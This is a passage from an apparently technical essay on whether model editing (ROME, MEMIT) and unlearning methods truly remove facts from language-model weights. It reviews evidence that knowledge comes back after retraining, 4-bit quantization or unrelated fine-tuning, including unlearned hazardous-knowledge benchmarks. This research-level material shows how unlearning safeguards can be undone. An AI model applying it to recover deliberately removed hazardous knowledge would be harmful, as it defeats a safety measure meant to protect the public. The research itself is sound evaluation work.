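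The same mask has to work for every edit. For ROME, Holmov and colleagues trained it on 3,000 CounterFact edits, each with its own edited matrix. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the inserted one while deleting few weights and keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model. They then tested the mask on edits not used in training, which were about other subjects but came from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, which changes several layers, the mask covered only one of them.

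| Method and model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Original answer beats inserted one (unseen edits) | Same top answer as the unedited model (unseen edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

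Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask can't have supplied the old answers, because its training never included those subjects. It may have learned which answers are common for a relation, and a common answer will often score higher than a particular wrong answer. But that probably doesn't explain how often the model's top answer was exactly the one it gave before the edit. So in most cases the edited model kept enough of the old fact to give it again.

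### How the new answer wins

To see what the mask removes, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's feed-forward and attention parts add to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits normally adds 0.13 to the score of the original answer. After an edit, it adds 4.55 to the score of the inserted answer, 35 times as much. Attention parts in later layers then respond far more strongly than usual to the signal from the edited subject. Holmov and colleagues call this overattention. On average, the model gave the original answer a probability of 0.045 before editing and the inserted answer a probability of 0.866 after a ROME edit.

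In Llama 3.2, the boost at the edited layer was modest, and attention surged later, in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced the same general pattern. In both models, the feed-forward parts after the edited layer contributed roughly what they had before, which Holmov and colleagues take as a sign that those parts still process the old fact. The mask removed the extra attention in both models.

They also kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. But more than a third of the edits still worked, so ROME must be able to make some edits without those weights.

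Holmov and colleagues also argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress old knowledge without overwriting any of it, and that this explains why edits don't reach related facts. The first claim is plausible for most of the edits they reversed, but between 18% and 32% of the unseen edits were not reversed, and those edits may have damaged the old facts. The second claim fits poorly with the error analysis by Cohen and colleagues, in which most failed queries after a ROME edit didn't bring back the old answer. The mask experiments also didn't include AlphaEdit or MEND, which choose their updates differently.

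Even so, the result means that when a ROME edit disturbs other facts, this is weaker evidence that the network doesn't store facts separately, because the signal the edit adds may cause the disturbance.

### What would count as removal?

An unlearning run can stop a model from expressing a fact while the weights still carry it, even though the run supplies no new answer to mask the old one. The fact is then hidden rather than removed, because removal requires that the weights no longer carry it.

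*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a thought experiment to define what it means to remove a fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If the method really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model trained and put through the same unlearning in our world. Randomness in training may still make the weights differ, but the difference must not depend on the year.

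Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, which depend on $Y$, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal means that the mutual information between $U(\theta)$ and $Y$ is zero:

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid U(\theta)\big) = 0$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before looking at the weights, and $H(Y \mid U(\theta))$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, $H(Y)$ is one bit. After true removal, someone could study the weights indefinitely and still guess the right year only half the time. The example uses adjacent years because the definition applies to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

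A more common standard compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted texts. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that exact unlearning, by this standard, requires unlearning and retraining to give the same distribution of weights, so agreement on a list of prompts isn't enough. They also point out that a request to remove a fact may not identify which texts to leave out, since the model could have learned the fact from records that nobody has traced. Deeb and Roger's definition avoids this problem because it refers only to the answer.

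Nobody can apply the definition directly, because that would require many copies of a model trained in worlds with different facts. But a test can provide evidence in one direction, that the fact remains. If someone who has the weights and no other source for the answer can still recover it, the weights must have contained it.

### Gradient difference and RMU

Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the training text. Gradient difference reverses this for the texts to forget and continues as normal for the texts to keep:

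$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

Training the model to lower $L$ makes the unwanted texts less probable and the others more probable, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha = 0$, the method becomes plain gradient ascent, which has nothing to protect the rest of the model. The forget term has no stopping point, because an improbable text can always become more improbable. The formula doesn't refer to where a fact is stored, so any change that stops the model from giving the answer will lower $L$, including one that leaves the stored fact alone and blocks it from reaching the output.

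RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains the model so that, on text about the unwanted topic, the activations in certain layers move towards random targets and later layers receive something close to noise. The training also keeps the activations on other text as they were. This changes the weights but doesn't require them to lose any facts. A model could achieve both results by learning to recognise the topic and scramble its own processing when it appears.

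Deeb and Roger tested both methods and a third, which trains the model on sentences stating each wrong answer to a question.

### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

One test of whether unlearning removes facts uses a set of facts that give no clue to one another. Researchers make the model unlearn all of them, then split them at random into two groups, T and V. They retrain the unlearned model on T and test it on V. If the model's answers to V return, those facts must still have been in the weights, because retraining on T can't have taught them. This return of unlearned facts is called held-out recovery.

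The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each dataset had five parts of 157 facts. Four parts (628 facts) served as T and the fifth as V. Deeb and Roger ran everything twice with different choices of V and averaged the results. Three datasets covered knowledge from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. One had questions about the years of major events in the twentieth century. Another drew on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, sorted into categories that share little content. The third was a version of WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping questions.

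They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed by disrupting one format alone. They also set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the knowledge to keep fell by no more than 5%. Their main measure is

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

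The original model gets the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format appears in both halves of the fraction.

All three methods had recovery rates of at least 88% on all three datasets. This slightly overstates how much came back, since guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, and the unlearned model would have regained 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge was still there by either measure.

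Stronger unlearning still left most of the facts in the model. Deeb and Roger used RMU to unlearn the dates of events, increasing its strength until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%. After retraining on T, its accuracy on V was still high.

Deeb and Roger checked whether retraining on T could itself have taught the model the answers to V. They invented people with random years of birth, so that no birthday could hint at another. When they took a model that had never learned any of these birthdays and trained it on T, its best score on V was 31.2%. That is only a little above guessing, and part of the gap may be luck, because they kept the highest score. This control would be much harder to run for pretrained facts, because it would need a Llama 3 that had never read about the twentieth century. Some leakage between T and V is therefore possible for those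 facts, though it would have to be large to produce recovery on this scale.

Deeb and Roger also tested the method on knowledge that was certain to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze that half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, while making the model keep the rest. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten, compared with 82% on those to be kept. The weights that had learned the birthdays hadn't changed, so the missing ones were still stored there but hidden. Retraining on T brought accuracy back to 83%.

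### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger also taught the birthdays to a model by ordinary fine-tuning, a shorter phase of training that follows pretraining, and then unlearned them without freezing any layers. Most of the birthdays were again recoverable after RMU, but the recovery rate was under 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

That is about as low as the recovery rate can be expected to go. If the original model answered nearly every birthday question correctly, a model that had never learned the birthdays would have a recovery rate a little above 31%. The test can recover birthdays, as it did easily when the first half of the layers still held them. So gradient difference may have removed most of these facts, or at least hidden them from this test.

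The likely reason is that the birthdays had been added recently, by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which further training can reverse. They warn that testing an unlearning method on fine-tuned facts may make it look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers usually want to remove.

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning in models that take images as well as text. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with fictitious identities and landmarks taught by fine-tuning. They ran the same unlearning method on each kind, with identical settings. In both models they tried, performance on the fine-tuned items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the pretrained ones declined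 much more slowly. The experiment measures how quickly knowledge disappears from the output, but doesn't test whether it could return.

Chew and colleagues also argue that removing pretrained knowledge must cost something. For fine-tuned facts there is a free solution in principle, which is to go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. No earlier version of the model has everything except one pretrained fact. In that case, they derive a lower bound on the retention cost, meaning the amount of other knowledge that the model loses:

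$$s_{\text{other}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{other}}(\theta_u) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here $s_{\text{other}}$ is the score on other knowledge, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$ are the weights before and after unlearning, $\gamma$ is the required drop in the target's score, and $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. One can reconstruct the form of the bound as follows. Suppose the target's score falls by at most $K$ for each unit of distance the weights move. For the score to drop by $\gamma$, the weights must then move at least $\gamma/K$. If the score on other knowledge is near a peak, with slope at most $\varepsilon_0$ and downward curvature at least $\mu$, a move of that length lowers it by at least the amount on the right.

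The bound is informative only if $\mu$ is positive. If facts were stored separately, some direction in weight space would lower the target's score and affect nothing else. The curvature along that direction would be zero, so the bound would rule nothing out. The bound therefore describes the damage unlearning does if knowledge overlaps, but it isn't evidence that knowledge does overlap.

### Recovery after general training

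Deeb and Roger retrained the model on the same kind of facts it had unlearned. Knowledge can also return after unrelated training, even when the model originally learned it by fine-tuning.

Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, worked with a version of Llama 2 that had memorised BBC news articles published after Llama 2's release. Before unlearning, it scored 64.2 on questions about the articles to forget, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer. A comparison model that had never seen those articles scored 33.1, presumably because some answers can be guessed. Unlearning lowered the first model's score to 40.2. Klochkov then fine-tuned it on a general collection of instructions and responses that was unlikely to include anything from the articles. Its score rose to 58.1, recovering about three quarters of the apparent loss.

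The model's MMLU score changed in the same way, falling from 40.0 to 33.2 after unlearning and rising to 40.8 after the instruction training. Unlearning probably damaged the model's general ability to answer questions and left many of the facts intact. If so, the low score reflected that damage more than a loss of the facts. A cleaner test would also give the instruction training to the model that never saw the articles and check that its score stays near 33.

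The model barely regained its ability to continue the articles word for word. Its score rose only from 12.3 to 14.3, far below the original 56.3, though it could again answer questions about the news. A single measure of whether a text has been forgotten would not show this difference.

### Recovery after compression

Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this alone can bring back unlearned knowledge. In the simplest form of quantization, each weight $w$ in a group moves to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values:

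$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

$N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the step between values. Zhang and colleagues show the effect of scale with a group whose largest weight is 200. The step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives.

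Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), a similar method that makes smaller updates once a text has become improbable. They combined each with training that protects other knowledge. On average, these combinations left 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after 4-bit compression. The table gives some of their results on the BBC news articles.

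| Model | Articles to forget, full precision | Articles to forget, 4-bit | Articles to keep, full precision | Articles to keep, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Never saw the articles to forget | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient difference | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| NPO with retain training | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
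| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Compression barely changed the score of the model that had never seen the articles, so it doesn't make a model better at guessing the answers. But it raised the score of the model unlearned with gradient difference from below that level to near the compressed original's. It also restored much of the knowledge that the unlearned model should have kept, which suggests that it was undoing the whole unlearning run. When compressed to 8 bits, the gradient difference model scored 26.9 on the articles to forget, so it had not recovered that knowledge.

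This is unusually clean evidence of residue. Retraining brings in new text, and one always has to ask what that text taught. Rounding to the nearest value uses only the weights themselves. It therefore can't add information about the answer:

$$I\big(Q(U(\theta));\,Y\big) \;\le\; I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)$$

Whatever the compressed model knows about the articles, the unlearned model's weights already contained.

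It is less clear why compression has this effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values. In *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu report that typical changes per weight are 47 to 828 times smaller than the rounding step, and infer that they round to zero. Most do, but a few weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny change pushes them across it, and these weights move by a whole step. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, these rare large jumps preserve the average change. The rounded update would then be a much noisier version of the original update, and perhaps the noise is enough to spoil it.

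The size of the effect also varies. Sadhu and colleagues at Lexsi Labs, who propose their own unlearning method, tested Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They report in one part of their paper that accuracy rose by 6 to 7 percentage points after 4-bit compression, and in another that it rose by up to 5. They also found that most of the methods whose effects survived compression had caused very little forgetting before it.

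### When nothing comes back

Recovering the old information after an edit or an unlearning run shows that it remained in the network, provided that the test didn't supply it. Failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because the next attempt might succeed. A comparison in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) shows how misleading such failures can be.

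After a hundred consecutive unlearning requests using gradient ascent, the language model Yi-6B collapsed. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the texts to forget and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the texts to keep. Xu and colleagues report that adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, compression and worked examples in the prompt all fail to restore models in this state. But brief retraining on the texts to forget raised accuracy to 80.0% on those texts and 65.0% on the texts to keep.

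The 80.0% is hard to interpret because the retraining used the unlearned texts and may have taught them again. The 65.0% is more revealing because the retraining didn't include the texts the model was meant to keep. Its ability on those texts must have survived the collapse in some form, though four other kinds of test didn't detect it.

Xu and colleagues sort unlearning runs by whether retraining can restore the target and whether other knowledge suffered. They found that retraining could reverse many runs, some of which had also damaged other knowledge. The runs it couldn't reverse had generally ruined the model. In one case with stronger updates, accuracy on both the target and other knowledge fell to zero, and retraining raised it only to about 2%. The information may well have been lost in that case, but the model was no longer usable.

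To predict which runs would be reversible, the researchers compared the models' activations before and after unlearning along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. The average shift was about 10 to 12 in two reversible collapses and 133 in the irreversible one. Output accuracy before retraining distinguished these cases far less clearly, because all three models did very badly.

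Developers want a model to lose the target permanently and nothing else. Xu and colleagues report a "seemingly irreversible" case that comes closer to this, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the texts to forget fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the texts to keep also fell considerably, by 14.1 points. Retraining on unrelated text is also a weaker test than retraining on the forgotten texts themselves, a tenth of which had been enough to restore performance in the main experiments. The result would be stronger evidence of permanent loss if retraining on half of the forgotten facts had also failed to restore the other half.

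Even that test has limits. It needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, so it can't easily be applied to a skill such as programming, where practising one part helps with the rest. Deeb and Roger also expect it to fail if the facts are each hidden in a different part of the network. Retraining on T would then uncover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden, even though they were still in the weights.

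## Why can retraining on some facts bring back others?

When Deeb and Roger retrained their unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, most of the other forgotten facts came back. This could happen because the facts share weights. Unlearning would have changed the shared weights, and retraining on a few facts would change them back, restoring the other facts too. But it could also happen if the network stores each fact separately. Unlearning might have left the stored facts intact and added a single mechanism that suppressed them all, which retraining on a few facts then undid.

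Only the first explanation counts against separate storage, so it matters that the second can also bring back held-out facts, as a small example shows.

### One suppression over many facts

An invented example is a memory with a row of weights, a key for each fact, and an output that means "true" if positive and "false" if negative. Each key has a 1 in a coordinate unique to its fact and a 1 in a topic coordinate that all the facts share. The weight on a fact's own coordinate is its answer, $+1$ or $-1$. The weight on the topic coordinate starts at 0, so each fact's output equals its answer.

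This memory stores its facts separately, because changing a fact's own weight changes only that fact. Its keys still overlap, by 0.5 when scaled to length 1. The smallest update that changes one fact would also change the others through the topic weight, even though changing only the fact's own weight would avoid this. So damage that grows with the overlap between keys is somewhat weaker evidence against separate storage than it first appears.

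Suppose an unlearning run lowers the topic weight to $-3$, which subtracts 3 from every output. A fact whose answer was $+1$ now gives $-2$, and one whose answer was $-1$ gives $-4$. The memory outputs "false" for every fact, but each answer is still stored as before.

Next, retrain the memory on $n$ of the facts, using the smallest update that returns their outputs to the old values. Each of these outputs has to rise by 3. If each retrained fact's own weight rises by $c$, the topic weight rises by $nc$, because all $n$ facts push on it:

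$$c + nc = 3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad nc = 3 \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

A fact left out of the retraining gets only the rise in the topic weight, which undoes $n/(n+1)$ of the suppression. If its old answer was $+1$, its output is $-0.5$ after retraining on one other fact. After retraining on four, its output is $0.4$, which makes it "true" again.

If the unlearning run had also set every fact's own weight to 0, the answers really would have been gone. The table gives the output for an untouched fact with and without this change.

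| Facts used for retraining | Hidden, old answer $+1$ | Hidden, old answer $-1$ | Erased, either old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $-2$ | $-4$ | $-3$ |
| One, with answer $+1$ | $-0.5$ | $-2.5$ | $-1$ |
| Four, two of each answer | $0.4$ | $-1.6$ | $-0.6$ |
| Four, all with answer $+1$ | $0.4$ | $-1.6$ | $0.2$ |

An untouched fact's output depends on its old answer when the answers are only hidden, and the two columns always differ by 2, whereas erasing the answers makes the output the same whatever the old answer was. Held-out recovery is evidence of this dependence, so it shows that the facts were hidden. It doesn't show that they shared storage, because this memory stored them separately.

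In the last row, an erased fact also gives a positive output after retraining on four true facts. Someone who tested only true facts would think that the memory had recovered them, when it had only learned to answer "true" to everything on the topic. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) criticizes earlier work on retraining for confusing recovery, which depends on what the network originally learned, with generalization, which doesn't.

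The remedy is to give the same retraining to a network that never learned the target and compare the results. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) did this in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, using image classifiers that had unlearned one class of image. They generated artificial data from the unlearned classifier and used it to retrain only the last layer. This largely restored the class for several unlearning methods, but for only some of them was the class restored more fully than in a classifier trained without it from the start. For the rest, the recovery may show only that the network's general features are good enough to pick out a new class.

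### Clauses that researchers can read off the weights

It is hard to check what unlearning did to a fact in a language model, because nobody can identify the weights that hold it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using networks with two layers of weights, trained on logical formulas. A typical formula has sixteen variables, each on or off, divided into four clauses of four. The network should output "yes" if all the variables in at least one clause are on. Each clause represents a fact.

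After training, one can see the clauses in the first layer of weights. Some hidden units have strong positive weights from the variables of the clauses they detect, and others suppress false alarms. Kodama and colleagues then made the networks unlearn a target clause in one of three ways:

- **Gradient ascent** trains the network to do worse on the target clause.
- **The task vector method** first trains a copy of the network to do better on the target, then takes the resulting change in the weights and subtracts it from the original network.
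- **Distillation** trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data that leave out the target.

They tuned each method on one standard formula so that the network no longer recognised the target clause at all but still recognised the others as well as possible. Finally, they trained the unlearned networks on the other clauses only. They counted the target as recovered if, within 60 rounds, the network recognised at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied it.

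| Method | Recovered, clauses with distinct variables | Recovered, clauses sharing variables | Distance from original weights, detecting units | Distance from original weights, suppressing units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% | 1.013 | 0.989 |

The distances are for clauses with distinct variables. A distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are perpendicular to the old ones. Gradient ascent and the task vector method made the target clause undetectable but hardly changed the weights that encode it.

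If no two clauses share a variable, each first-layer weight comes from a variable that belongs to only one clause. The clauses still share the hidden units and their outgoing weights, but most of the weights belong to a single clause. These networks still recovered the target in 83% of the task vector runs. As in the illustration, held-out recovery didn't require the facts to be thoroughly mixed. But recovery was more common when clauses shared variables, so shared weights seem to help too. Both explanations can be true of the same network.

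The distillation results are weaker evidence than they seem that the distilled networks lacked the target clause. We would expect a distance near 1 from any network that starts from new random weights, even one that had learned the target. The failure to recover also proves little, because the distilled networks failed to reach the threshold even after training on *all* the clauses, including the target. Training on the target alone took them a median of 17 rounds. The better reason to think they lacked the clause is that they started from scratch and never saw examples of it.

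### Does recovery retrace the erasure?

Kodama and colleagues considered two ways that training on other clauses might revive the target. If unlearning had moved the weights only slightly, any small disturbance to them might happen to restore the target. Or the training might systematically reverse what unlearning had done.

To find out, they looked at the weights that lead from one clause's variables into one hidden unit. Let $d_0$ be the move from the unlearned weights back to the original ones, and $d_f$ the move that the further training actually made. They split $d_f$ into a part $d_f^{\parallel}$ that lies along the same line as $d_0$ and a part perpendicular to it, and calculated

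$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

A move in a random direction would give an average fraction of about 0.42 for a clause of four variables and 0.29 for a clause of eight. After training on unrelated clauses with distinct variables, the averages were 0.98 to 1.00 for the task vector method and 0.96 to 0.99 for gradient ascent, which are too high for random drift to explain.

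However, the fraction may overstate how precisely training retraced the erasure. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, so any training may tend to raise or lower their weights together. Two such changes would lie along nearly the same line whatever caused them. The fraction also doesn't depend on sign, so a network that moved further *away* from its original weights would score just as high. The target clause's return in most of the task vector runs is stronger evidence of a reversal.

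The size of the weight changes also suggests that unlearning disturbed all the clauses, though only the effect on the target was large enough to notice. Training on other clauses changed the weights for the target clause about as much as the weights for the clauses the network had kept. If unlearning had altered only the target's record, there would have been little to restore elsewhere.

### The form of the sentence

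In a language model, sentence form might play the part of the topic weight. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that whether forgotten facts return often depends more on the form of the retraining sentences than on their subject.

They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, with a version of Llama 2 that had learned all of them. They made the model unlearn ten authors, retrained it in one of two ways, and then tested whether it could again supply an unlearned author's full name when given other details, such as a place and date of birth. They retrained some copies on other questions about the unlearned authors, such as where a named author was born, and others on questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model had not unlearned.

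The second kind of retraining revived more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions of the right form about the wrong authors brought names back after a few updates, while even long retraining on questions about the right authors brought back none. This is surprising because the questions about the right authors contained the names the model had to produce.

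Similarity of form may not be the whole explanation. The questions about the right authors also go from the name to a detail, while the test goes from details to the name. Language models often fail to use a fact in the reverse direction, so these questions might have done little for the test however they were worded. A fairer comparison would include questions about the right authors that go from details to an answer other than the name.

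Yoon and colleagues have more direct evidence about what the unlearning run suppressed. They divided each answer into template words, such as "The full name of the author is", and keywords, which are the name itself. They then compared how badly the model predicted each part:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so unlearning was suppressing the template more than the name. All the answers share the template, just as all the facts in the illustration share the topic weight. Retraining on answers about other authors lifts the suppression of the template, and the names that follow it return. Training a model to refuse certain questions is designed to suppress answers, and Yoon and colleagues found that names hidden this way came back far more easily than names hidden by unlearning.

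They also tried rewording the forgotten questions in many ways before the unlearning run. The loss ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer returned. But the retraining questions still used the original wording, which differed from that of most of the unlearned questions. Retraining with equally varied questions might work better. The model had also learned these facts by fine-tuning, and unlearning seems to remove such facts more easily than facts from pretraining.

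Yoon and colleagues re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had linked recovery to shared subject matter. Its texts differed in length, so models retrained on the more relevant texts had often received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates and used its best score during retraining, much of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored the original answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

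They attribute this to form as well, because the filler scores about as similar to the test questions as the Harry Potter passages do (0.18 against 0.19). The measure counts how many single-character changes would turn one text into the other. Mock Latin seems unlikely to share much sentence structure with English questions, and scores this low may reflect chance overlap between letters. A simpler reading is that almost any further training weakened the suppression. The filler can't have taught the model anything about Harry Potter.

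### Damaged memories before language models

Researchers knew about this kind of recovery decades before anyone tried to make a language model unlearn. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Hinton and Plaut credit the first description to Hinton and Sejnowski in 1986. Hinton and Plaut trained a network with 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units on 100 pairs of random binary patterns, so that each input pattern produced its partner. They then trained it on 5 new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, and its memory of the old pairs deteriorated.

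Retraining the network on 50 of the old pairs at first improved the other 50 almost as fast as the retrained ones. Retraining it on only 10 had the same effect on the other 90. The pairs were random, so none contained information about the rest.

Hinton and Plaut attributed this to distributed storage. If the knowledge of each pair is spread over many connections, retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. In a semantic network, repairing one node would not repair the others. Recovery therefore looked like a sign of the kind of storage that Ramsey, Stich and Garon soon described.

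However, their analogy suits the suppression explanation just as well. Suppose you photograph your computer screen with the camera in focus, and a colleague then changes the focus. You can photograph the screen again, compare the two pictures, and work out a correction that will sharpen any other picture taken at the blurred setting. This works because the pictures share a camera, even if they show different things and are kept in separate albums.

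Does a common suppression explain what happened in these early networks? Partly, in some of them. To analyse the effect, Hinton and Plaut took a simple network with no hidden units and added random noise to its weights. If the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, two of them overlap by about 0.5 on average, which is the same overlap as in the illustration. Every such input contains a common part, namely the average of all the inputs, and noise that acts on this part shifts the outputs for all the associations together. About half the variance in their errors is common to them all, and retraining on a few associations corrects it for the rest. Hinton and Plaut calculated that a little retraining on 50 out of 100 associations should improve an untouched one by this fraction of the improvement in a retrained one:

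$$\frac{50 \times 0.25}{1 + 49 \times 0.25} \approx 0.94$$

Here 0.25 is the expected transfer from one association to another.

But recovery doesn't need this common part. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) analysed linear networks with $n$ weights and random inputs that average zero, and so have no common part for a suppression to act on. They let all the weights drift at random, then retrained the network on $n_2$ of its associations. On average, the squared error on each of the others fell by the fraction $n_2/n$, because retraining cancels the drift along the $n_2$ directions that the retrained inputs occupy, and any other random input lies partly along those directions. If the inputs were all perpendicular, retraining on one group wouldn't reduce the error on the rest.

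After this sort of random damage, recovery shows that the associations overlap, so the early researchers had good reason to read it that way. Stone and Jupp describe such recovery as a necessary consequence of distributed storage, and point out that the associations can be unrelated. If the same neurons stored your French and your ability to ride a unicycle, and you had forgotten both, practising on the unicycle could improve your French.

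The inference doesn't carry over to language models, because unlearning is much more likely than random damage to create a single suppression shared by all the target facts. An unlearning run is designed to push those facts in the same direction, often using sentences of the same form.

A later result shows how much depends on the kind of damage. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), Stone and Jupp kept the same linear networks but produced forgetting by shrinking all the weights towards zero. Retraining on some associations now made the others *worse* on average. Suppose the weights shrink to a fraction $r$ of their old size, so that an untouched association with target $d$ has an error of $(1-r)d$. Retraining the others adds an unrelated contribution, which is as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one. If its size is $(1-r)e$, the average squared error becomes

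$$(1-r)^2\,(d^2 + e^2)$$

which is larger than before. The storage was equally distributed in both studies, and only the damage differed. So a lack of recovery doesn't show that a network stores its facts separately, any more than recovery shows that it doesn't.

### The scrambled keyboard

Stone, Hunkin and Hornby (2001), in *Predicting spontaneous recovery of memory*, looked for the same effect in people. Participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard and, after a period of forgetting, relearned some of them. Their memory for the other letters also improved. It improved less in a control condition, which Stone and Jupp compare to learning new associations instead of relearning old ones, so general practice can't account for the whole effect.

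Suppression might still be the explanation. Participants could have lost access to the old layout as a whole, perhaps by confusing it with an ordinary keyboard, and relearning a few letters could have brought it back to mind. Learning something new would not have done so, so the control condition doesn't rule this out.

The evidence from people is also mixed. At least one study failed to find the effect, and psychologists have long known of an opposite effect, in which showing people part of a learned list makes them recall less of the rest. Stone and Jupp suggest that differences in materials and procedures may explain the disagreement. In one experiment, people who were shown some of the words from a row recalled the row better when those words appeared in their original positions than when they appeared elsewhere. The keyboard task also preserves positions, but the network models have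 no obvious counterpart.

### What would lasting removal cost?

Recovery alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, but trying to remove one fact permanently might. In the illustration, setting a fact's own weight to 0 removes its answer, and retraining on the other facts won't restore it. The other facts keep their answers.

In a full superposed memory, by contrast, removing one fact can change others. In the earlier memory with two weights and three facts, setting the first fact's output to 0 while keeping the second at 1 lowers the third from 1.17 to 0.31. Restoring the second and third facts would also restore the first, so the removal can last only if at least one of them stays changed.

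The question is therefore whether lastingly removing one fact always makes the model lose some others. If very different methods all caused such losses, mainly among facts whose keys overlap with the target's, that would be strong evidence against separate storage. If no other facts were lost, that would show only that the target could be changed separately, since a superposed memory with spare capacity can also lose one fact without losing others.

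A test of whether a network stores facts separately has to work on the network's existing weights. Distillation builds a new network, so it can leave out a fact with little effect on the others, regardless of how the old network stored that fact.

The damage one unlearning run does to other knowledge is only an upper limit on the damage that removal requires. When Yoon and colleagues varied the wording of the questions to be forgotten, the names stayed forgotten for longer, and the model's average score on the authors it was meant to remember was higher (0.31 instead of 0.16). If shared storage had forced a trade-off between the two, more lasting removal should have done more damage. Much of the original damage must have come from the repetitive wording of the unlearning data. The relevant measure for storage is the least damage any method can do while achieving a removal that survives retraining.

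## Do these results count for or against separately stored beliefs?

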